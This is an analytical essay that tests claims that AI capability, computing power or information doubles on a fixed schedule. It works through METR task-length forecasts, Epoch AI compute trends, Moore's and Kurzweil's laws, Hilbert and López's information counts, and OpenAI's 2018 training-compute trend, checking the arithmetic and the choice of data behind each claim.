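# Does AI capability double on a fixed schedule?

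## What a doubling claim says and how it can be checked

Engineers, investors and journalists often describe the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) by a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. Depending on the claim, the quantity may be the number of chips in data centres, the amount of text a model reads, the money a company spends, the length of the tasks a model completes or its score on a test. Doubling times for these quantities range from under three months to more than three years.

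Three recent claims show how much doubling claims vary. An article in the Turkish business daily Dünya, *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor* ("AI's power doubles in 7 months"), is about computing capacity. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that the world has about 20 million AI chips and that the number should double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. The boldest claim is in an academic paper, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which extends a seven-month doubling until AI is "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

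The 5,000-fold increase that O'Neill and colleagues forecast is in the length of tasks a model can complete. Their data come from METR, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, which estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. O'Neill and colleagues used the task length at 80% success, set GPT-4's value to 1 and fitted a trend to ten OpenAI models released between February 2019 and November 2025. They forecast that a model in 2030 will complete, four times out of five, tasks that take a person 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 completes at that rate. If GPT-4's tasks took one minute, the new ones would take two working weeks. That would be a very large change, but O'Neill and colleagues leave open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

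### The arithmetic

A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every T months has, after t months, the value

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Setting t to 12 gives the yearly growth factor, a = 2^(12/T). Solving for T converts that factor back to a doubling time, T = 12 · ln 2 / ln a, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, publishes many of its rates in both forms. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) lists a factor of 5 a year as a doubling time of 5.2 months, a factor of 2.5 as 9 months and a factor of 1.49 as 1.7 years.

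| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 10.8-fold | about 145,000-fold | 2.9 years |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 380-fold | 5.8 years |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 32-fold | 10 years |
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 19.9 years |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so going from seven months to three and a half raises it from about 3.3 to about 10.8. At these speeds, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives an inaccurate estimate of the doubling time. Growth of 228% a year corresponds to a doubling time of seven months, but this shortcut gives less than four.

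Small errors in T grow in the same way. A 5,000-fold rise takes about 12.3 doublings, or 86 months at seven months each, from March 2023 to about May 2030. O'Neill and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 6.8 months for METR's whole series of 32 models, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 7.8. Over 86 months, a doubling time of 6.0 months produces a rise of about 20,600-fold, roughly ten times the 2,100-fold rise produced by a doubling time of 7.8 months.

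### Fitting a line on a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal factors: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula above shows why analysts like such axes:

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

This is the equation of a straight line that rises by one unit, or one doubling, every T months. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

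Real data scatter around the line. The usual method is to plot the natural logarithm of each value against its date and choose the line ln x = α + βt that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The doubling time is T = ln 2 / β. The scatter also gives an interval for the slope β. Dividing ln 2 by each end of that interval gives an interval for T, with the ends swapped because a steeper slope means a shorter doubling time.

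Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, for example, estimates how many AI chips were sold in each quarter since 2022 and converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. The fitted trend grows 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means capacity doubles every seven months (interval six to eight).

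Such an interval covers only the scatter in the data and assumes that one constant rate held throughout the trend window (the span of dates that supplies the data). An estimate from a different window can fall outside the interval. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also published by Epoch AI, starts in 2024 and finds growth of 2.5-fold a year. This is slower than the earlier estimate mainly because it leaves out 2023, when the boom after ChatGPT made quarterly additions grow roughly sixfold in a year, and neither calculation contains a mistake.

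The straight line is also an assumption. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's task lengths and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. METR had placed it far in the future. The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential, so a good straight-line fit is weak evidence against a later bend. Ge and colleagues argue only that the data are consistent with both shapes, and they offer no rigorous forecast of their own.

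The choice of data series matters too. O'Neill and colleagues accompany their forecast with a chart of twelve doubling times. The shortest, based on five data points, is 3.3 months, the time it takes for the size of the smallest model that passes a certain test to halve. The longest is 37 months, for new industrial robots in China. They began with 298 series, kept the 158 that rose and fitted an exponential curve tolerably well, and picked twelve of those as representative. Because they discarded the poor fits first, the chart cannot show how common steady exponential growth is among measures of AI.

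### Four distinctions

The input that analysts track most closely is computing work, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). By Epoch AI's count, the FLOP used to train leading language models have grown fivefold a year since 2020, but that figure doesn't measure how much the models improved. If an achievement grows as the input raised to a power ε, its doubling time is the input's doubling time divided by ε. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how governments could verify limits on AI development, uses a model in which installed computing capacity doubles every six months and ε is one half, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. Capability in the same model is an index from 0 to 1. It takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only about three more to reach the top, because better models speed up research. The model's numbers are all assumptions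 or follow from assumptions, but they show that an input can double steadily while the resulting achievement has no constant doubling time.

**Stock and flow.** The title of Epoch AI's seven-month estimate refers to "global AI computing capacity", which suggests a stock, all the chips in existence. The estimate is fitted to quarterly sales, which are a flow. If sales had always grown at one rate, the stock would grow at that rate too. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a time. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on a later Epoch AI estimate, gives figures for both. Measured by capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), the stock of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The chips sold in the latest quarter added 3.3 times as much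 of this capacity as those sold in the same quarter a year earlier. Measured by peak arithmetic speed, the same stock grew only 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. These three growth factors correspond to doubling times of about 5.5, 7 and 8.7 months.

The forecast of 200 million chips seems to have this problem. Satariano and colleagues cite Epoch AI, whose nine-month figure describes the computing power of newly sold chips. If they took their rate from that figure, they applied it to the number of all chips. Each newer chip is more powerful, so the number of chips should grow more slowly than the computing power.

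The frontier is the best value reached by any AI model up to a given date. It can never fall, whereas an average drops when companies release many small, cheap models. Some analysts use a measure between the two, such as Epoch AI, whose fivefold yearly growth in training FLOP is a trend among the top five models. O'Neill and colleagues fitted the line behind the 5,000-fold forecast to the 10 of 32 models in METR's data with "gpt" in their names, so it tracks one company's releases rather than the frontier or the average.

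"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as FLOP, dollars and minutes do. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which only differences are meaningful. 20° looks like twice 10°, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model estimated from many tests, is also an interval scale. Epoch AI reports that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 and gives no doubling time. A rise from 150 to 164 looks like 9%, but if the zero point were 100 points higher, the same rise would run from 50 to 64 and look like 28%.

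A percentage score on a single test has a zero point but also a ceiling of 100%, so a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly cannot double its score. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that leading models already exceed 90% on popular tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that scores on leading tests often reach the ceiling within two years of the tests' release.

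Task length avoids both difficulties because minutes can double without limit. But measuring capability in minutes is a choice. Someone could just as reasonably use the logarithm of task length. The same models would then gain a fixed amount every seven months, and the 5,000-fold rise would become 12.3 equal steps.

### What "processed information" could mean

Some claims concern the information that AI processes. The phrase has no agreed meaning, and there are at least four candidates.

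- *Hardware capacity* is the arithmetic that chips could perform, whether or not they are busy. For newly sold chips it doubles every seven or nine months, depending on the trend window. Per dollar spent on chips it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- *Bits stored or sent* are the yes-or-no values on disks and in networks. They include films, backups and duplicates that no AI model ever reads, so their growth rate describes storage and telecommunications more than AI.
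- *Text read in training* is usually counted in tokens. A token is the unit of text, image or sound that a language model reads or writes, for text often a piece of a word. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), which relays figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, puts the doubling time of training datasets at eight months.
- *Tokens handled in use* grow faster. According to TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, Google went from 480 trillion tokens a month to 3.2 quadrillion in a year, a doubling time of about 4.4 months. El Universal's *25 veces no es 25 por ciento* repeats the investor Cathie Wood's figure of 25-fold growth in a year, or 2.6 months per doubling. It comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to many companies' models.

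Even token counts differ in what they include. Google counts tokens processed, while the memory maker SanDisk, in a forecast that TechRadar examines, counts tokens generated. A count of processed tokens can also include repeated text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens AI agents use on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, which the model has already read and keeps in memory.

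### Questions to put to a doubling claim

1. *What is counted?* Others can check a count of FLOP, tokens or minutes. "Performance" needs a unit first. Laptop Mag's *Microsoft CEO brags, AI model performance is "doubling every 6 months"* reports such a claim by Satya Nadella, and the reference list of *Jolting Technologies* (2025) contains a 2024 news headline, from a Microsoft conference, in which "AI capabilities" double at the same pace.
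2. *Who counts, and did they measure anything?* In Fortune (2025) the analyst Shay Boloor judges that Google can probably double its capacity to serve users every six months. This is an expectation about one company. SanDisk, which sells storage for AI data centres, labels its token forecast illustrative.
3. *Over which trend window?* The answer should include the number of data points. A rate computed from two dates, like the one for Google's tokens, comes with no scatter from which to estimate an interval.
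4. *How steady has the growth been?* Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but Epoch AI found it nearly flat until mid-2024, after which it roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.
5. *What does the rate say about capability?* Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At 80% success the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

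## The claim that information technology doubles every year

Claims that information technology doubles every year usually rest on Moore's law, or on a broader law that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil built on it. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described growth only in the number of components on a single chip, counted at the point where each component costs least. Adding components spreads a chip's fixed costs over more of them, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that this number had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", in a passage reproduced by WikiChip, and expected the rate to hold for at least ten years. He therefore projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, which is about 64 doubled ten times.

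The projection came true. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed part of the gain to finer lines, which had shrunk from about 25 micrometres wide in 1961 to 5. Lines five times finer fit about 25 times as many components in the same area, which accounts for fewer than five of the fourteen doublings since 1961. The rest came from larger chips and more ingenious design. Moore then added newer data that included more microprocessors, which are less densely packed than memory chips. He lowered the future rate to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year", which reduces the expected growth over a decade from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold. Moore's yearly doubling therefore applies only to components per chip up to 1975.

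Kurzweil (2001) revived the yearly figure in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, but applied it to computing power instead of the number of transistors. He started from Moore's two-year rate and added that smaller transistors also switch faster, because electrons have less distance to travel. Twice as many transistors running twice as fast give four times the computing power every 24 months, which is equivalent to doubling every 12 months.

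By 2004 the claim covered much more than chips. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, wrote that the power and price-performance of "information-based technologies" was "now roughly doubling every year", and that this held for many technologies measured in many ways. Price-performance is how much computing, storage or transmission a fixed sum of money buys. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) credited the idea to Moore, saying that under Moore's law "information technologies double their power every year". Moore did not project this in 1965 or 1975. Other versions also circulated at the time. IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a marketing paper, credits Moore with a doubling of performance every 18 to 24 months.

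### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he worked out how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. By his reading, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic axis instead of forming a straight line. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

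The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, and together the S-curves form a long exponential. As one technology approaches its limit, researchers put more money into the next, which is usually already used in some niche. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors were well established in portable radios. Kurzweil expected the fifth technology, the shrinking of transistors on flat chips, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

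Kurzweil's essay answers two objections. One came from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who had suggested that Moore's law might be only "a set of industry expectations and goals", which companies meet because they plan to. Kurzweil replied that the trend began decades before the first chip, with the machines that tabulated the United States census of 1890. This is a good defense of exponential growth in general, but it is weaker support for yearly doubling, because doubling took three years with the early machines. If Isaac's explanation is right, we would expect the pace to be faster in the chip era, as it was.

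Others objected that exponential growth always exhausts some resource, as when rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. Kurzweil held that innovation draws on the tools produced by earlier innovation and on the variety of the surrounding world, and that neither will run out soon. He put the physical limits of computation at least a century away. Even if he is right that the limits are distant, that would allow fast growth but not determine its rate.

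For the pace he offered a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge then grows at the constant rate c₁c₂, and computing power per dollar with it. This is ordinary exponential growth. To make it accelerate, he multiplied V in the second equation by N, the amount of money that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially:

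dW/dt = c₁c₂N(t)W

Now the growth rate is c₁c₂N(t) and rises with spending. The doubling time is ln 2 / (c₁c₂N), so it should halve whenever spending doubles. Kurzweil measured neither of the constants. (The solution he printed simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of t², which accelerates less than his equations do.)

The curve that he fitted to the 49 machines is a full double exponential:

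calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The slope of the exponent in Kurzweil's curve gives a doubling time for computing power per dollar of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and about 14.5 months in 2000. The curve does not reach yearly doubling until around 2015, after Kurzweil wrote that it was already happening.

### The forecast against Kurzweil's later figures

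Kurzweil has kept his chart up to date for more than two decades. He presented the new version in *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview on the website of the venture capital firm Bessemer. The chart runs from a 1939 German computer, at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, to a 2023 Google machine, at 130 billion. That is an increase of about 20 quadrillion times, or 54 doublings in 84 years, one every 18.6 months.

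For the later part of the period, Kurzweil also reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. If the comparison ends in 2023, as his chart does, the doubling time is 16 months. Yearly doubling over those 18 years would have produced a gain of 262,000 times, about 23 times the gain he reports.

Subtracting the later gain from the total gives a doubling time of about 19.5 months for 1939 to 2005. Growth did speed up, but the doubling time fell only to 16 months. The 2001 model requires a far larger speedup, since each doubling of spending on computers should have halved the doubling time, and spending grew from almost nothing in 1939. Kurzweil no longer describes a curve that bends upwards. In 2001 he wrote of his chart that "I didn't get a straight line", but in the 2024 interview he called the trend "an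 absolute straight line". The two statements cannot both be true of the same trend, and only the first allows a doubling time that shrinks to a year and then below it. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which is also slower than yearly doubling.

The essay also made forecasts for specific years. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second per connection) and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. At 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ that year, about 150 times less. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 reduces the shortfall to roughly 90 times. On his curve, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in about 2017, so the forecast was about six years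 early over a span of 22. A small error in the doubling time compounds into a large error in the predicted amount of computing, but it shifts the predicted date much less.

Some of Kurzweil's other series did double in about a year. The table below converts the figures he gave in 2001 and 2024.

| Series | Years | Time to double (or halve) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
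| Computing power per dollar | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Computing power per dollar | 1990s | about 1 year |
| Computing power per dollar | 2005–2023 | 16 months |
| Computers connected to the internet | 1980s to 1990s | 1 year |
| Power of wireless communication | around 2001 | 10 to 11 months |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2005 to about 2023 | 14 to 15 months |
| Width of the smallest parts of devices | around 2001 | 4 years |

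Kurzweil's best case is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. The number doubled yearly in both periods, even though it was a thousand times larger in the second. But this growth came from people and organisations joining a network, and it has to slow once most of them have joined. For computing power per dollar, his yearly doubling comes from the 1990s, the steep end of his curve as it stood in 2001. His personal example is slower than yearly doubling. In the 2006 talk, he counted 24 doublings since he arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a student in the 1960s, which is one every 20 months over about 40 years.

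His broader forecast has been more accurate than his yearly figure. He predicted that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper beyond the limits of any one technology, and his chart had not flattened as of 2023. He also used the trend for planning, working on text recognition in the 1970s and leaving speech recognition, which needs more computation, until the 1980s. Such planning works whether the doubling takes 12 months or 18, as long as the rate is roughly steady.

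### A count of the world's information capacity

Kurzweil himself chose the machines and series behind all of this evidence. Martin Hilbert of the University of Southern California and Priscila López of the Open University of Catalonia instead tried to count everything, using a method they describe in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012). They covered 60 technologies, including books, vinyl records, television, hard disks and mobile phones, and drew on more than 1,100 sources. For 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, they estimated how much information the world's devices could store, how much they communicated and how many instructions per second they could carry out.

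Hilbert and López first published their results in *Science* in February 2011, and USC's *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011) summarizes them. They revised some of the rates in 2012. The table converts both the original and revised rates with the formula from the previous section.

| Capacity, 1986–2007 | Yearly growth, 2011 | Doubling time | Yearly growth, 2012 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
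| Application-specific computing | – | – | 86% | 13.4 months |
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18.2 months | 61% | 17.5 months |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months | 28% | 34 months |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months | 25% | 37 months |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 11.9 years | 7% | 10.2 years |

None of the five doubled every year. Their growth rates varied widely, from computing, the fastest, to broadcasting, which grew about as fast as the world economy. Television carried more than 90% of all the information communicated in 2007, so the total grew slowly even though telephone and internet traffic rose by more than a quarter each year. Popular accounts tend to obscure these differences. Kevin Kelly's *The Amount of Information in the World*, published on The Technium, correctly converts the 2011 rates to doubling times of 18, 34 and 40 months, but then gives 18 months for technology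 as a whole.

Computing comes closest to Kurzweil's claim. General-purpose computers, such as laptops, servers, phones and games consoles, let users decide what to run. Application-specific computers sit inside other equipment and do a single kind of job. Hilbert and López included three types of these: signal processors in devices such as modems, microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images on screens. They acknowledged that their inventory of application-specific computers is incomplete.

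The capacity of both groups together rose from 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 to 196 quintillion in 2007, a doubling every 14 months. It also accelerated:

- from 1986 to 1993 it doubled every 17 months;
- from 1993 to 2000, every 13.3 months;
- from 2000 to 2007, every 12.4 months.

Computing capacity came very close to doubling every year in the last seven years of the period, after growth had sped up, much as Kurzweil described. This happened because the mix of devices changed. General-purpose machines' share of capacity fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007, and GPUs overtook microcontrollers as the largest source in the mid-1990s. GPUs do many simple calculations in parallel, which is also why companies later used them to train AI models.

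This still falls short of confirming Kurzweil's law, which concerns what a dollar buys. Hilbert and López added up the computing power of all the world's machines, and that total rises when people buy more computers as well as when computers improve. If the world spent more on computers each year, the computing power of an average dollar must have grown more slowly than the total. The data also cover only four dates, which give three growth rates. Hilbert and López chose so few because reliable statistics are scarce, and called three periods the minimum for judging the shape of a growth curve.

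### Why compression matters

Hilbert and López (2012) needed a common unit to count vinyl records and hard disks in one total. In the second part of their article, they explain that the obvious unit, the bit, has two meanings. One is a place in a machine that can hold a 0 or a 1. The other comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 defined a bit as the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. A 0 or 1 that the receiver could have predicted takes up space but carries no information in Shannon's sense.

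Compression removes the predictable parts of data. Most readers can follow a sentence with many of its vowels missing, so those vowels are largely redundant. Video contains far more redundancy, because neighbouring points in a picture tend to look alike and each picture resembles the one before. Hilbert and López therefore asked how much space each kind of content would need under the best compression methods of 2007, with no loss that a person would notice. They called the result "optimally compressed" bits.

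Their worked example is one megabyte of disk space full of video. They assumed that people stored video uncompressed in 1986, and the best compression method of 2007 would have reduced it to a sixtieth of its size. A megabyte of disk space in 1986 therefore held video that would fill only 0.017 megabytes with the 2007 method. Improvements in typical compression methods raised this figure to 0.33 by 1993 and 0.45 by 2000. It reached 1 in 2007, when people used the best method. The amount of information stored thus rose 60-fold over these 21 years, although the disk space stayed the same.

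The amount of information stored or transmitted thus grows with the number of devices, the capacity of each device and the quality of compression. In a second, invented example, the number of devices doubles, each holds three times as much and compression improves sixfold. Information then grows 36-fold (2 × 3 × 6), although hardware capacity grows only sixfold. In reality, compression improved less. Hilbert and López estimate that an internet connection of a given speed carried three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. That adds about 5% a year over 21 years, a noticeable share of a 28% growth rate.

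The count will need a new reference year when better methods appear, and the correction removes repetition only within a file. Two copies of a film on the same disk both count in full, so the storage figures measure how much the world's devices could hold, not how much of the content was original.

Hilbert and López could not make a similar adjustment for computing. A better algorithm lets the same chip finish the same task in fewer steps, just as better compression lets the same disk hold more. They remark that an algorithm that runs twice as fast is worth about a year and a half of hardware progress. To include such gains, they needed to know which algorithms the world's computers run and how often, and nobody collects those statistics. The 58% therefore understates the growth in useful computing by an unknown amount.

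### Data created each year

Companies that sell storage prefer another measure, the amount of digital data created and copied worldwide each year. The market research firm IDC estimated it in a series of reports called the Digital Universe, which the storage maker EMC paid for. EMC (2011) announced that the world's information was "more than doubling every two years" and would reach 1.8 zettabytes (1.8 trillion gigabytes) that year.

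The yearly figures show somewhat faster growth than the headline. According to the previous year's announcement, now on Dell's website (Dell, 2010), the total rose by 62% to 0.8 zettabytes in 2009, and IDC expected it to reach 1.2 zettabytes in 2010. At those rates, the total would double in 17 months and 20.5 months respectively. The next increase, to 1.8 zettabytes, also gives a doubling time of 20.5 months. IDC's *The Digital Universe Decade* (2010) forecast 44 times as much data in 2020 as in 2009, which is a doubling every two years. EMC added that data were growing faster than Moore's law, but this is true only of the version that Moore adopted in 1975.

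These numbers are not comparable with those of Hilbert and López. IDC counted the data produced each year, including copies, at the size devices stored it, compressed or not, so a camera with an inefficient file format raises the total. The sponsor also had a commercial interest in large figures. Even so, none of IDC's growth rates from these years is as fast as doubling every year.

### The story of the 11 hours

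A much more extreme claim, still in circulation, is that human knowledge doubles every 12 hours or soon will. It probably comes from the IBM paper of July 2006, which relayed a projection that the world's "information base" would double every 11 hours by 2010. IBM did not say who had made the projection or how. The paper is about the cost of storing too much data, and it recommends IBM's own services as a remedy.

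The projection that data would double every 11 hours cannot be right. IDC estimated that the world created 1.2 zettabytes of data in 2010, or about 10²² bits. If a stock of that size doubled every 11 hours, within three months it would contain more bits than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰). IDC's estimates for 2009 and 2010 imply a doubling time of about 15,000 hours, more than a thousand times as long. The other growth rates in the IBM paper are also much lower. Business e-mail was growing by 25 to 30% a year, doubling roughly every three years, and one American bank's data took at least 12 months to double.

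It is unclear who changed 11 hours to 12 and "information base" to "knowledge". The second change matters more, since IBM was writing about digital data in storage, much of which it considered worthless. Kurzweil made the same distinction in 2004, writing that doubling the size of a file of radiation readings from space adds data without adding "order", his word for information that fits a purpose.

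## Computing power used to train and run AI

The best-known doubling time in AI comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which researchers usually cite as "AI and Compute", compared fifteen well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, trained on two graphics cards for less than a week. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI concluded that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law.

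OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways, and used both where it could. The first method counts operations. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times and needed 0.75 billion multiply-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as running the finished network, because the program also works backwards through the network to adjust it. Multiplying these figures gives just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second method uses the hardware's speed and running time. Two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, ran for about five and a half days at an assumed third of their top speed, which also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

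OpenAI aimed for its compute estimates to be right within a factor of two or three. Compute doubled about 18 times from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, so a threefold error would change the doubling time by only about 0.3 months. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes 2012 to 2017 well.

### Extending the trend to 2025

If the trend had continued after AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, the largest training run of July 2025 would have come 27 doublings later and used about 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That month, Elon Musk's company xAI released the language model Grok 4, which had the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the trend's projection is about 50,000 times too high. A projection from OpenAI's rounder figure of tenfold growth a year is still about 17,000 times too high.

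There were too few AI chips to make a run of that size feasible. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Running nonstop at top speed, all those chips together would have needed about 20 years to complete the run.

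The trend failed almost immediately. For a language model, the count of operations comes to about six for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) and every token of training text. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3 used only about twice as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier growth rate, compute would have doubled nine times in the 31 months between the two systems, but it doubled once. Growth then sped up again. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is a doubling every 5.8 months.

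The early pace depended on researchers having room to add chips affordably, and they soon used up that room. According to OpenAI, most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics processors. Large results used 10 to 100 over the next two years, and by 2017 better methods of dividing the work, along with specialised chips, allowed many more. Chips improved, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to run more of them in parallel and being willing to pay for them. A well-funded laboratory can afford to move from two chips to a few hundred, but each further tenfold increase costs nearly ten times as much as the one before.

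By a rough calculation, sustaining the trend would have required $1 trillion of hardware for a single run by early 2024, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's annual spending on computer hardware. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. The calculation assumes that the figure was $5 million and that a dollar bought 35% more computing each year, so spending had to rise about 8.5-fold a year. Within two months of OpenAI's publication, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would quickly become unaffordable.

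OpenAI knew that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it might last several more years because companies already owned far larger fleets of chips for running models and could use them for training. It also warned that past growth cannot show how long growth will continue. Companies later spent far more on training, as OpenAI thought they might, but the increase took much longer than it would have with a doubling every 3.4 months.

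### The current trend in training compute

Epoch AI uses the same two methods to estimate training compute for a database of more than 3,700 models. It measures the trend at the frontier using language models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they were released. It reports that their training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six), which means it has doubled every 5.2 months (interval of 4.6 to 6).

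Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models of all kinds grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (interval 3.7 to 4.6). Two years earlier, it had found almost the same rate, fourfold a year, for 2010 to 2022. Its estimate has held up better than OpenAI's, since it barely changed with a large amount of new data. But when Epoch AI fitted only the models released after February 2022, it estimated 4.4-fold growth a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval corresponds to doubling times between about 20 months and 3.4 months (OpenAI's original figure). Two years of data are too few to tell these rates apart.

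The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. Both methods need facts that only the developer has, either the size of the model and its training text or the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI acknowledged in its May 2026 newsletter that it has limited data after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers keep such details private. If growth had continued at fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Running at a third of their top speed, 750,000 H100-equivalents would take about 100 days to do that much computation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has twice that capacity, so the hardware for such a run exists, but no published figure shows whether anyone has carried one out.

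Companies' total computing capacity is indirect evidence of how fast training compute is growing. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Capacity grew about fourfold a year, near the lower end of the interval for training compute. But training compute may grow at a different rate, because training uses only part of that capacity. In 2025 OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that the 5.2-month trend measures.

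### How much of the growth companies buy

The yearly growth in training compute is the product of two factors: how much more developers spend on a run, and how much more computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI has training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar rising 1.49-fold:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of it. Over five years at these rates, spending on a training run rises about 525-fold, while the computing power each dollar buys rises about sevenfold. If spending stayed flat, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

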